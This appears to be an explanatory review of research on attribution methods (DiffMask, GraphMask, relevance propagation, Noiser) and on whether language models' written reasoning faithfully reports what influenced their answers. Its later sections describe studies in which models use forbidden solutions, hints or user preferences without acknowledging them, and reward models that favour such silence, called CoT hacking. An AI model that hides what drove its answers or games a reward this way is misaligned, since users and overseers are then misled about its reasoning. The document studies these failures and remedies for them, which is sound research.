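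For question answering, De Cao and colleagues studied a 24-layer BERT. One question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. In the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Exact erasure discards the question and keeps little more than the answer, because the model still selects "Stanford University" when there is nothing else to choose from. This can't be how the model chose the answer from the full passage. DiffMask's scores, averaged over the layers, are high for the question, the words about practising in both sentences and all the candidate places.

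Conditioning the gates on successive layers shows roughly when each word can be dropped. The small networks drop conjunctions and prepositions almost immediately, but they usually keep proper nouns until after layer 14. They drop "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 layers. In the highest layers they mask over 95% of the words, and the model still gives its original answer more than 90% of the time. When BERT's answer was wrong, DiffMask kept the words of the correct answer in about 60% of cases, and the researchers suggest that the correct answer was still a candidate. The 60% would be better evidence for this if the researchers had also reported how often DiffMask kept other wrong candidates.

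This timeline shows the layer at which a small network can predict from the hidden states that a word is unnecessary. The model may not use that information at the same layer, or at all. Near the top of the model, the hidden states must contain most of the answer, so the gates there can make nearly the same mistake as erasure. The scores from lower and middle layers are therefore more informative.

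### GraphMask

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, apply the same approach to networks that operate on graphs. All three had posts at both Amsterdam and Edinburgh. In a graph network for question answering, the nodes could be mentions of people and places, with edges between mentions that share a name or a document. At each layer, every node receives a message along each of its edges and combines them into a new vector. GraphMask learns which messages the network can do without:

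$$\tilde m_{u,v} = z_{u,v}\, m_{u,v} + (1 - z_{u,v})\, b.$$

The method replaces unnecessary messages rather than deleting them, because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of those neighbours are removed. The gate $z_{u,v}$ depends only on the message and the states of the two nodes at that layer. An earlier method also gave its gates information from later layers, which could reveal the answer.

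The toy task is again counting. A central node has 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the network predicts whether one colour is more common than another. The relevant edges are exactly those of the two colours being compared.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
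| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The last two rows differ only in amortisation, so comparing them shows its effect. Integrated gradients did much better here than on the digits, although the researchers had to choose a cut-off for it.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then studied a three-layer network that answers questions by combining several documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy changed by only 0.4%. About half of the retained edges were in the bottom layer. When the researchers fitted the gates to each example separately, 91% of the retained edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. To check which result was right, they removed whole layers. Accuracy fell by 26% without the bottom layer and by 7% without the top one. This is some of the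 best evidence for amortisation because it comes from a real model rather than a toy model.

GraphMask also corrected an earlier conclusion about coreference edges, which join different expressions for the same person or thing. The network's developers had removed these edges, seen little loss of accuracy and inferred that they hardly mattered. GraphMask kept some of them, mostly where the two expressions did not share a name. Only 2.3% of the retained coreference edges duplicated a name match, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges. The network apparently relies on them in a few hard cases, which barely affect its average accuracy.

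In semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, GraphMask kept just 4% of the messages in one network and 16% in another, and F1 fell by less than a point in both. These networks already have a built-in gate on each message, but the gate values are a poor measure of importance. When the researchers dropped the messages with the lowest gate values, 42% of the total, F1 fell by 16 points. The built-in gates seem to scale messages rather than filter them.

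Five runs of GraphMask with different random seeds kept largely the same edges (Fleiss's kappa was 0.65 for question answering and 0.74 to 0.79 for role labelling). This agreement shows that the choice of edges was not arbitrary, though all five runs could share the same mistake.

### Source and prefix in machine translation

A translation model writes one word at a time, using the source sentence and the words it has already written (the prefix). *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measures how much each contributes to a prediction. All three researchers had Edinburgh affiliations, with Voita and Titov also at Amsterdam and Sennrich also at Zurich. Their experiments cover only translation. The method could also be applied to summarisers, which combine a source with a prefix too, but the findings may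 not hold for them.

Masking can show that the source matters without showing what share of the prediction it accounts for. Voita and colleagues instead use layerwise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score for the next word and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, without losing any. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$. Leaving out a bias term, unit $i$ receives

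$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}.$$

If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 75%, 25% and none of the relevance. At the input, the relevance is divided between the source words and the prefix words. Voita and colleagues scale the total to 1 for each new word, so the source's share falls as the prefix's share rises.

For the first word, there is no prefix and the source accounts for everything. Its share then declines as the translation gets longer.

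The researchers trained English–French models on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs. To imitate a faulty translation, they gave a model the start of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix. The source sentence's share of the influence on the prediction fell sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. The model had begun to continue the French text rather than translate the English.

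Standard training may encourage this because the prefix is always correct in training, while in use it is the model's own output, which can contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Minimum risk training avoids it by scoring whole translations that the model produces. With unrelated prefixes, a model trained this way gave the source a larger share than any of the other models did. Replacing 10% of the prefix words at random during training also increased the source's share, as did using more training data. Replacing source words in the same way reduced it.

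It is less certain that a low source share marks real hallucinations, since Voita and colleagues imposed the bad prefixes themselves. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied mistakes the model made without imposed prefixes. They altered English source sentences by adding misspellings, capitals or an extra token, then collected about 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became unrelated to the source. For instance, a misspelled sentence about American elections became a notice about who may delete comments. Using the same kind of relevance propagation, they found that the source's share was slightly higher in these cases. A more telling sign was that relevance was concentrated on a few source words and hardly moved from one step to the next.

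Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, studied hallucinations that occurred naturally. They used 3,415 suspicious German–English translations, 323 of which professional annotators had judged to be hallucinations. They measured the source's share of influence on each translation with another attribution method, ALTI+. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) had already used ALTI+ to show that a model largely ignored its source when tampering with the prefix made it hallucinate. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a hallucination as more suspicious than a translation that isn't one.

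| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the translation | 83.0 | 93.5 |
| Source's share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 98.7 |
| NLI between source and translation | 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 98.5 |

A low source share identified detached translations, which have no connection to the source, very well but partial hallucinations only moderately well, perhaps because the measure averages over all the words in the translation. Xu and colleagues also looked mainly at detached translations, so the two results conflict. The studies used different attribution methods and obtained their errors differently, and nobody has separated the effects of these two differences. The results on natural errors are more relevant to ordinary use, and they support using the source share as a warning sign. However, comparing the translation directly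 with the source, as the NLI checks do for summaries, worked as well or better.

Relevance propagation has a weakness of its own. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, show that counting only positive contributions, as Voita and colleagues do, can make the result almost independent of a network's later layers. Each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and such products lose information quickly. For example,

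$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.504 & 0.496 \\ 0.496 & 0.504 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After three such steps, the two inputs receive nearly equal relevance whichever output is being explained. In one image network, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that methods in this family show the information behind a decision rather than score the inputs.

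Sixt and colleagues tested image networks, not translation models, and the source's share did change when training changed, so the method's results depended on the model. But Voita and colleagues chose to count only positive contributions after finding that the heatmaps showed unreasonable patterns when negative ones were included, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Objections to masking

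Masking avoids this problem because it runs the actual model, but on inputs unlike any in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the consequences with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which the model never saw while learning the task. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. Although both models learned the same thing about "superb", its importance is 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other because of the random starting weights.

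Their remedy is to include randomly masked copies of the texts in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend this by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch, and add a statistical test for whether masked texts are still unusual inputs for the model. Attribution methods that use masking became more faithful after this training, but the measure of faithfulness was also based on masking, which may favour them. Neither remedy helps with a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

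DiffMask's learned replacement vector only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The vector is trained to preserve the model's output, but the model itself was not trained on text in which that vector replaces half the words. ContextCite probably has a milder form of the problem because it removes whole parts of a document and leaves ordinary text.

Masking scores also vary between models that perform about equally well. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked words in order of importance until the prediction changed, and gave higher scores when this took fewer words. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although their F1 scores were nearly equal at 90.3 and 90.7. RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

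About 91% of the comments in the validation set are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so a good model's prediction should stay the same. A low score therefore doesn't mean that RoBERTa's explanations are worse. Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use such scores to compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models.

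These difficulties would matter little if there were a known correct answer to check against, but such answers exist only for artificial tasks. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so success on artificial tasks doesn't transfer easily. DiffMask's perfect score on digits is therefore a reason to try it on BERT, but not to trust every attribution it gives there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists unnatural inputs and the choice of replacement among the common causes of misleading attributions.

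### Noiser

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, try to keep the altered inputs close to normal ones. Ghasemi Madani was by then at Trento, and Gema, Zhao and Minervini were the Edinburgh co-authors. Instead of removing a token, Noiser adds a limited amount of random noise to its embedding, the vector that represents it:

1. For each token, find the largest amount of noise $k_i$ that leaves the model's predicted next word unchanged.
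2. Take the smallest of these amounts, $k_{\min}$.
3. Add noise of that size to each token in turn. The token's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the predicted word.

If noise of up to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 can be added to three tokens without changing the prediction, each token gets 0.3, the largest amount that leaves the prediction intact whichever token receives it. Even small noise can produce an unnatural input, because most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word.

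The researchers tested Noiser on six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete facts such as the sport LeBron James plays, name a word related to an earlier one despite a distracting sentence in between, and continue a Wikipedia text. The faithfulness score is the logarithm of a ratio to random attributions, so 0 means no better than random.

| Task | Noiser | Removing one token at a time | Best gradient method |
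|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.81 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Related words | 5.07 | 3.01 | 2.58 |
| Wikipedia texts | 5.58 | 3.67 | 2.55 |

Noiser had the highest average score on all three tasks. The score adds the results of two tests, one that mostly keeps the important tokens and one that mostly removes them. On the facts task, Noiser barely beat one-at-a-time removal when the important tokens stayed (0.31 against 0.27, averaged over the models). Nearly all of its lead came from the test that removes them (1.50 against 0.19). Both tests set random parts of the embeddings to zero, which creates the kind of unfamiliar input that Noiser is meant to avoid.

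The choice of $k_{\min}$ also matters less than the paper suggests. A fixed amount of noise, based only on the size of the model's embeddings, scored 1.72 on facts and did better than $k_{\min}$ on both Gemma models. It avoids the ten search steps per token needed to find $k_{\min}$.

In another test, Llama 3.3 70B received the highest-scoring half of the words and had to guess the missing fact. It succeeded for 51% of the prompts when the scores came from one-at-a-time removal and 45% when they came from Noiser. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues rightly present this as a measure of plausibility, because a large model can guess "basketball" from the name LeBron James regardless of which words the smaller model relied on.

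## Written explanations and training on preferences

Noiser and the other attribution methods give each word of the input a score. A language model can also write an explanation of its answer, such as "I added the passengers and the crew". This is easy to read, but an experimenter can't compare it directly with the effect of removing a word. Researchers therefore test written explanations indirectly, by looking for ones that contradict each other or by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer.

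### Contradictions between explanations

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2020), by Camburu, Shillingford, Minervini (then at University College London) and colleagues, presented an automatic search for contradictory explanations. It was tested on a natural language inference model that reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation. A second network then predicts the label from the explanation alone.

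The search relies on a reverse model, which reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that might lead to that explanation. One premise described a man snowboarding in midair:

1. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the original model predicted entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside."
2. A program turned this explanation into contradictory ones. It does this by deleting "not" or by replacing a phrasing typical of one label with a phrasing typical of another.
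3. The reverse model read the premise and a contradictory explanation and wrote a new hypothesis, "The guy is outside."
4. For the new hypothesis, the original model predicted contradiction and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 contradictory pairs. After removing duplicates and allowing for unrealistic hypotheses, Camburu and colleagues estimated that 443 remained, or 4.5% of the examples. The true number is probably higher, because the program accepted only exact matches with the contradictions it had prepared.

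A contradiction between a model's explanations shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a model is given the same picture with two questions. Its answer to whether there is an animal is "yes, because there is a dog", and its answer to whether there is a husky is "no, because there is no dog". One explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may have detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in the model's vision. The snowboarding model's label depends only on its explanation, so its contradictions probably reflect faulty reasoning more than false reporting. Consistent explanations can also be unfaithful. For example, a model's explanation could always be that it added the passengers and the crew, even if it copied the licence figure every time.

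### Hints that change the answer

The second kind of test starts with a known influence on the model's answer. Suppose the model's summary of the ferry article gives the number of people as 48, but gives it as 60 when the user writes "I think it was 60". If the model then explains that it got 60 by adding the passengers and the crew, its explanation omits the remark that changed its answer.

In a typical hint test, the experimenter asks a question with and without a hint and keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The acknowledgement rate is

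$$\frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

The hint may be a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", a line of metadata containing the answer, or a visual mark beside one option. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints on questions that the model answers correctly without them, so the model's own mistakes are less likely to look like effects of the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is less likely to give the hinted answer by chance. Most of these studies use another language model to check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

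### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

Ferreira and two colleagues, all at Amsterdam, used a test of this kind to study training on preferences. One of the three, Titov, was also at Edinburgh. The researchers designed two tasks in which the prompt contains a cue and an instruction not to use it.

In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The instruction is "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In the counterfactual version, the solution to an unrelated problem replaces the solution to the model's problem.

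In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill the blank in a sentence such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of \_\_\_ service and products." The model is instructed not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. The counterfactual version replaces "toolmaker" with a neutral word such as "person".

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results. A larger Llama model judged whether each response acknowledged using the cue. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 95% of Math Book responses but only 79% of BiasQA responses, where it tended to find stereotypes the response had not stated. The BiasQA acknowledgement rates are therefore probably too high.

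Llama 3.1 8B already used the solutions before any further training. With greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next word), it answered 74.8% of the Math Book problems correctly when the prompt included the solution and 56.7% when it didn't. It acknowledged using the solutions in only 1.6% of its responses.

### Why silence earns a higher reward

A reward model scores only the text. If a language model writes the same working whether it solved the problem or copied the answer, both responses get the same score, so training on that score cannot favour solving the problem.

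A reward model can give a correct response a higher score when it does not mention using prohibited information. Ferreira and colleagues had a language model write three responses to each of 200 problems: one wrong, one correct that admitted using the provided solutions, and one correct that did not mention them. They scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma. When the prompt prohibited using the solutions, the correct responses that did not mention them scored highest on average, followed by the correct ones that admitted using them and then the wrong ones. Without the prohibition, correct responses scored well whether or not they admitted using the solutions.

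A reward model can reasonably give a lower score to a response that admits breaking an instruction, but it cannot do the same to a response that breaks it silently. A language model can therefore score highest by using the solution without mentioning it. Ferreira and colleagues call this CoT hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

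The text of a model's reasoning does not contain all the information needed to tell which steps matter, so even a better reader could not fully identify them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and proposed looking for an error. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed. People probably have the same difficulty, given how easily assertive wording misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

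### What selection and training did

Ferreira and colleagues used the reward models in two ways. In best-of-16 selection, the language model generates 16 responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows the results for the Gemma reward model, in percent.

| Task | Responses | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book | Correct, with the solution | 75.2 | 93.6 |
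| Math Book | Correct, without the solution | 56.4 | 78.6 |
| Math Book | Acknowledged, with the solution | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| BiasQA | Stereotypical, with the profession | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| BiasQA | Stereotypical, without the profession | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| BiasQA | Acknowledged, with the profession | 23.3 | 30.3 |

In Math Book, selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% when the model had the solution, while acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues see this as increased potential for deception, but two facts weaken the evidence. Selection raised accuracy even more when the solution was missing, so the advantage from having it shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, although the model still benefited from the solution without saying so. The drop in acknowledgement amounts to about three of the 254 test problems.

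BiasQA gives much clearer evidence. Selection barely changed the choice of pronoun when the profession was left out, but raised stereotypical answers by almost 16 points when it was included. The difference between the two conditions grew from 7.6 points to 20.9. Acknowledgement rose by only 7 points.

The second use was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model itself. For each training prompt, the model wrote ten responses. Training then made the response with the highest reward more probable relative to the one with the lowest. Ferreira and colleagues tried two reward models, the one based on Gemma and a smaller one based on Llama. They generated answers both by greedy decoding and by a majority vote among 16 sampled responses. Across two tasks, this gave eight comparisons. In seven of them, the cue made a larger difference after training than before, and acknowledgement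 either rose by less or fell.

### Warning the reward model

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model some of the missing information:

1. The language model answers the original prompt.
2. It also answers the counterfactual prompt, which lacks the cue.
3. If the two answers differ in a specified way, a program adds a disclaimer to the first response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
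4. The reward model scores the response with the disclaimer, and this score guides the selection or training.

The researchers compared two rules for adding the disclaimer. Strategy D adds it whenever the answers differ. Strategy C adds it only when the first answer is the one the cue favours and the second is not. For Math Book, this works out as follows:

| Answer with the solution | Answer without it | Disclaimer under D | Disclaimer under C |
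|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Yes | No |

The two strategies treat right answers the same way. D also penalises many wrong answers, so a right answer that depended on the solution is less disadvantaged relative to competing answers. D's advantage is that nobody needs to know which answer the cue favours.

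In best-of-16 selection with the Gemma reward model, C lowered Math Book accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5%, and D lowered it to 92.3%. A drop is the intended result, because a model that ignored the solutions would score about 78.6%. In BiasQA, C reduced stereotypical answers from 72.4% to 57.5%, and D reduced them to 65.7%. The rate was 51.5% when the profession was missing. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the information about which answers had changed, not just from the wording.

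For DPO, Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was the one the cue favoured, the answer changed when the cue was removed, and the response didn't acknowledge the cue. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Training | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
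| – | None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama | Ordinary DPO | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama | DPO with D | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama | DPO with C | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemma | Ordinary DPO | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemma | DPO with D | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Gemma | DPO with C | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

C did better than ordinary DPO in all eight comparisons, and D in six. But the gains in Math Book were small. C lowered the percentage by 1.4 to 3.6 points, and D raised it slightly with the Gemma reward model. Under majority voting, even the models trained with C gave unfaithful explanations more often than the model before DPO.

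The BiasQA results are far better, with D beating C in three of the four comparisons. But some of this improvement may have little to do with stereotypes. With the Gemma reward model and greedy decoding, D reduced stereotypical answers from 65.9% to only 64.1% when the profession was present. When it was missing, they rose from 48.4% to 54.3%, which accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between the two conditions. One possible reason is that the model learned to use a default pronoun more often. A model that always answered "his" would give the same answer with and without the profession, so it would never receive a disclaimer.

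### The need for good counterfactuals

The method requires someone to know what the cue is and how to remove it cleanly. This was easy in both tasks because the researchers had put the cue in the prompt or knew which word to replace. In ordinary use, the cue that the model should not use might be a tone of voice or details scattered across a long document. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one language model could look for such features and another could rewrite the prompt without them, but they did not test this.

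Even a good counterfactual prompt gives noisy evidence if the model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a model can solve a problem unaided 70% of the time. If it solves the problem honestly and the program compares this with a single counterfactual response, that response will be wrong 30% of the time, and the honest solution will then get a disclaimer. This may partly explain the weak Math Book results, since the model often, but not reliably, solved the problems without help.

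The researchers also tested the models trained on Math Book on 300 software questions, with a similar forbidden list of solutions. Compared with ordinary DPO, DPO with C reduced the effect of the solutions in three of four comparisons, and DPO with D did so in two. Acknowledgement stayed at about 2% or less. The training may have carried over slightly to a new subject with the same kind of cue, but the test gives little evidence about other kinds of cue.

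### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as evidence of unfaithfulness. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. They then examined the same behaviour with several other methods.

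One method replaces the chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, much as Arakelyan and colleagues left out FLARE's later steps. Among chains of thought that had failed the hint test, the answer changed for more than 20% in many settings and for 60% in one. The models were therefore using some of this text, although it may still have left out other things they used.

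Another method collects many responses to the same hinted question and estimates the chance that at least one in $k$ mentions the hint. For $n$ responses that follow the hint, $c$ of which mention it, this is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With the professor hint and 16 responses, the chance that at least one response mentioned the hint was nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise in this chance with $k$ as a sign that single responses are merely incomplete. But if each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses would be $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, while a user who saw only one response would still have a 90% chance of seeing no mention of it. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra responses barely raised this chance for the small models.

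Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the prompt without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains of thought the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c),$$

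averaged over the questions. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.1. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

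This shows that the model doesn't always settle on its answer before writing such reasoning. But the reasoning can still mislead a reader. In the ferry case, a user's remark that 60 people were rescued might lead the model to write "The 12 crew must have left too, and 48 and 12 make 60." The written sum could then produce the 60 in the summary. The reader would see the sum but not the remark that caused the model to write it.

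Part of the dispute is about which property the word "faithful" refers to. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three separate properties of a chain of thought $C$ that leads from a prompt $P$ to an answer $A$:

- Sufficiency means that $C$ leaves little uncertainty about $A$, so the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness means that $P$ says almost nothing more about $A$ once $C$ is known, so the mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
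- Necessity means that changing $C$ would change $A$.

Reasoning that carries part of the hint's influence is necessary, but it is incomplete if the hint also affects the answer directly. Completeness matters most in Math Book because the instruction was about one particular source of information. The user needs to know if the model used that source, however much the rest of the working contributed.

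Hint tests measure whether a model acknowledges a hint, which is narrower than whether its explanation is faithful to the computation. A model can mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), who use hint tests in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, state that acknowledgement does not establish that the reasoning reflects the computation.

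In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought by reading them. The experts agreed closely, but their labels do not settle whether the reasoning was faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot see a model's actual reasoning. The most common sign of unfaithfulness, at 24%, was skipping steps, which Zaman and Srivastava might well call incompleteness. Even by these labels, 185 correct answers had unfaithful reasoning and 189 wrong ones had faithful reasoning, so faithfulness was not the same as correctness. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found a similar separation without human labels. They compared the earlier steps that each step actually depended on with those that the text presented as its support. Larger mismatches consistently went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but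 not with more mistakes.

### Hint tests on reasoning models

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer reasoning models write much longer chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the same study found that outcome-based reinforcement learning improved acknowledgement at first, but the gains levelled off early.

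Young gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, so small differences between models or studies are not very informative.

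A keyword count showed a much larger difference within single responses. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but in 28.6% of their answer text, so someone who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations that users see. They gave eleven frontier models questions with a suggested answer and asked them to end by naming any information they had relied on. Nine of the models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of these cases, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two kinds of case better, at 55% and 23%. The paper's score covers both kinds of error by averaging the share of influential suggestions a model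 credits and the share of those without influence that it doesn't credit. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best of the eleven models scored 0.66.

All of these tests put the hint next to the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested cues that come from elsewhere. All five authors, including Minervini, are at Edinburgh. Each of their 5,000 prompts with cues asks for a view on a question, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and includes evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence is either a direct summary of those leanings or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer them. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool that the model has supposedly called.

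Gema and colleagues also apply a stricter criterion than a mention, requiring the reasoning to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. For answers that followed the preference, all 15 open-weight models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tools was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Across all responses to prompts with a cue, every model followed the preference without stating this decision more often when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points.

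Part of the explanation could be that a model missed some of the cues. But when asked directly, all 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. A more serious limit is that an answer can match the user's preference without being caused by it. The researchers reduced this problem by including a prompt only if the model had taken no firm position on the same question without a cue. Their choice of judge also affected the rates, although the main findings held with a second judge from a different company.

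These results matter for agents, which get much of their information from tools and documents. A test that puts hints only in the user's message could make an agent's reasoning look more informative than it is in practice.

### Training models to report influences

Zhou and colleagues' own training method, CREDIT, uses the same kind of evidence as Ferreira and colleagues' disclaimer, but without a reward model. The model answers a question once with a suggestion present and then four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if at most one of the four answers matches it, and as irrelevant if at least three do. The researchers discard cases where exactly two match. They then rewrite the model's final statement about what it relied on so that it agrees with this result, and train the model on the corrected response.

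Using four answers reduces the noise. If a model would give the suggested answer 70% of the time anyway, a single comparison would wrongly attribute the answer to the suggestion 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for CREDIT's rule.

After this training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final statement. Training on several types of information partly carried over to new types. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of other types, so even this method depends on having the right counterfactuals.

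*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's chain of thought when a second model can use it to predict the first model's answers to changed inputs. The reward therefore depends directly on the model's behaviour, unlike the rewards from Ferreira and colleagues' ordinary reward models. But the improvement for cues that push a model towards an answer did not extend to cues that push it away from one.

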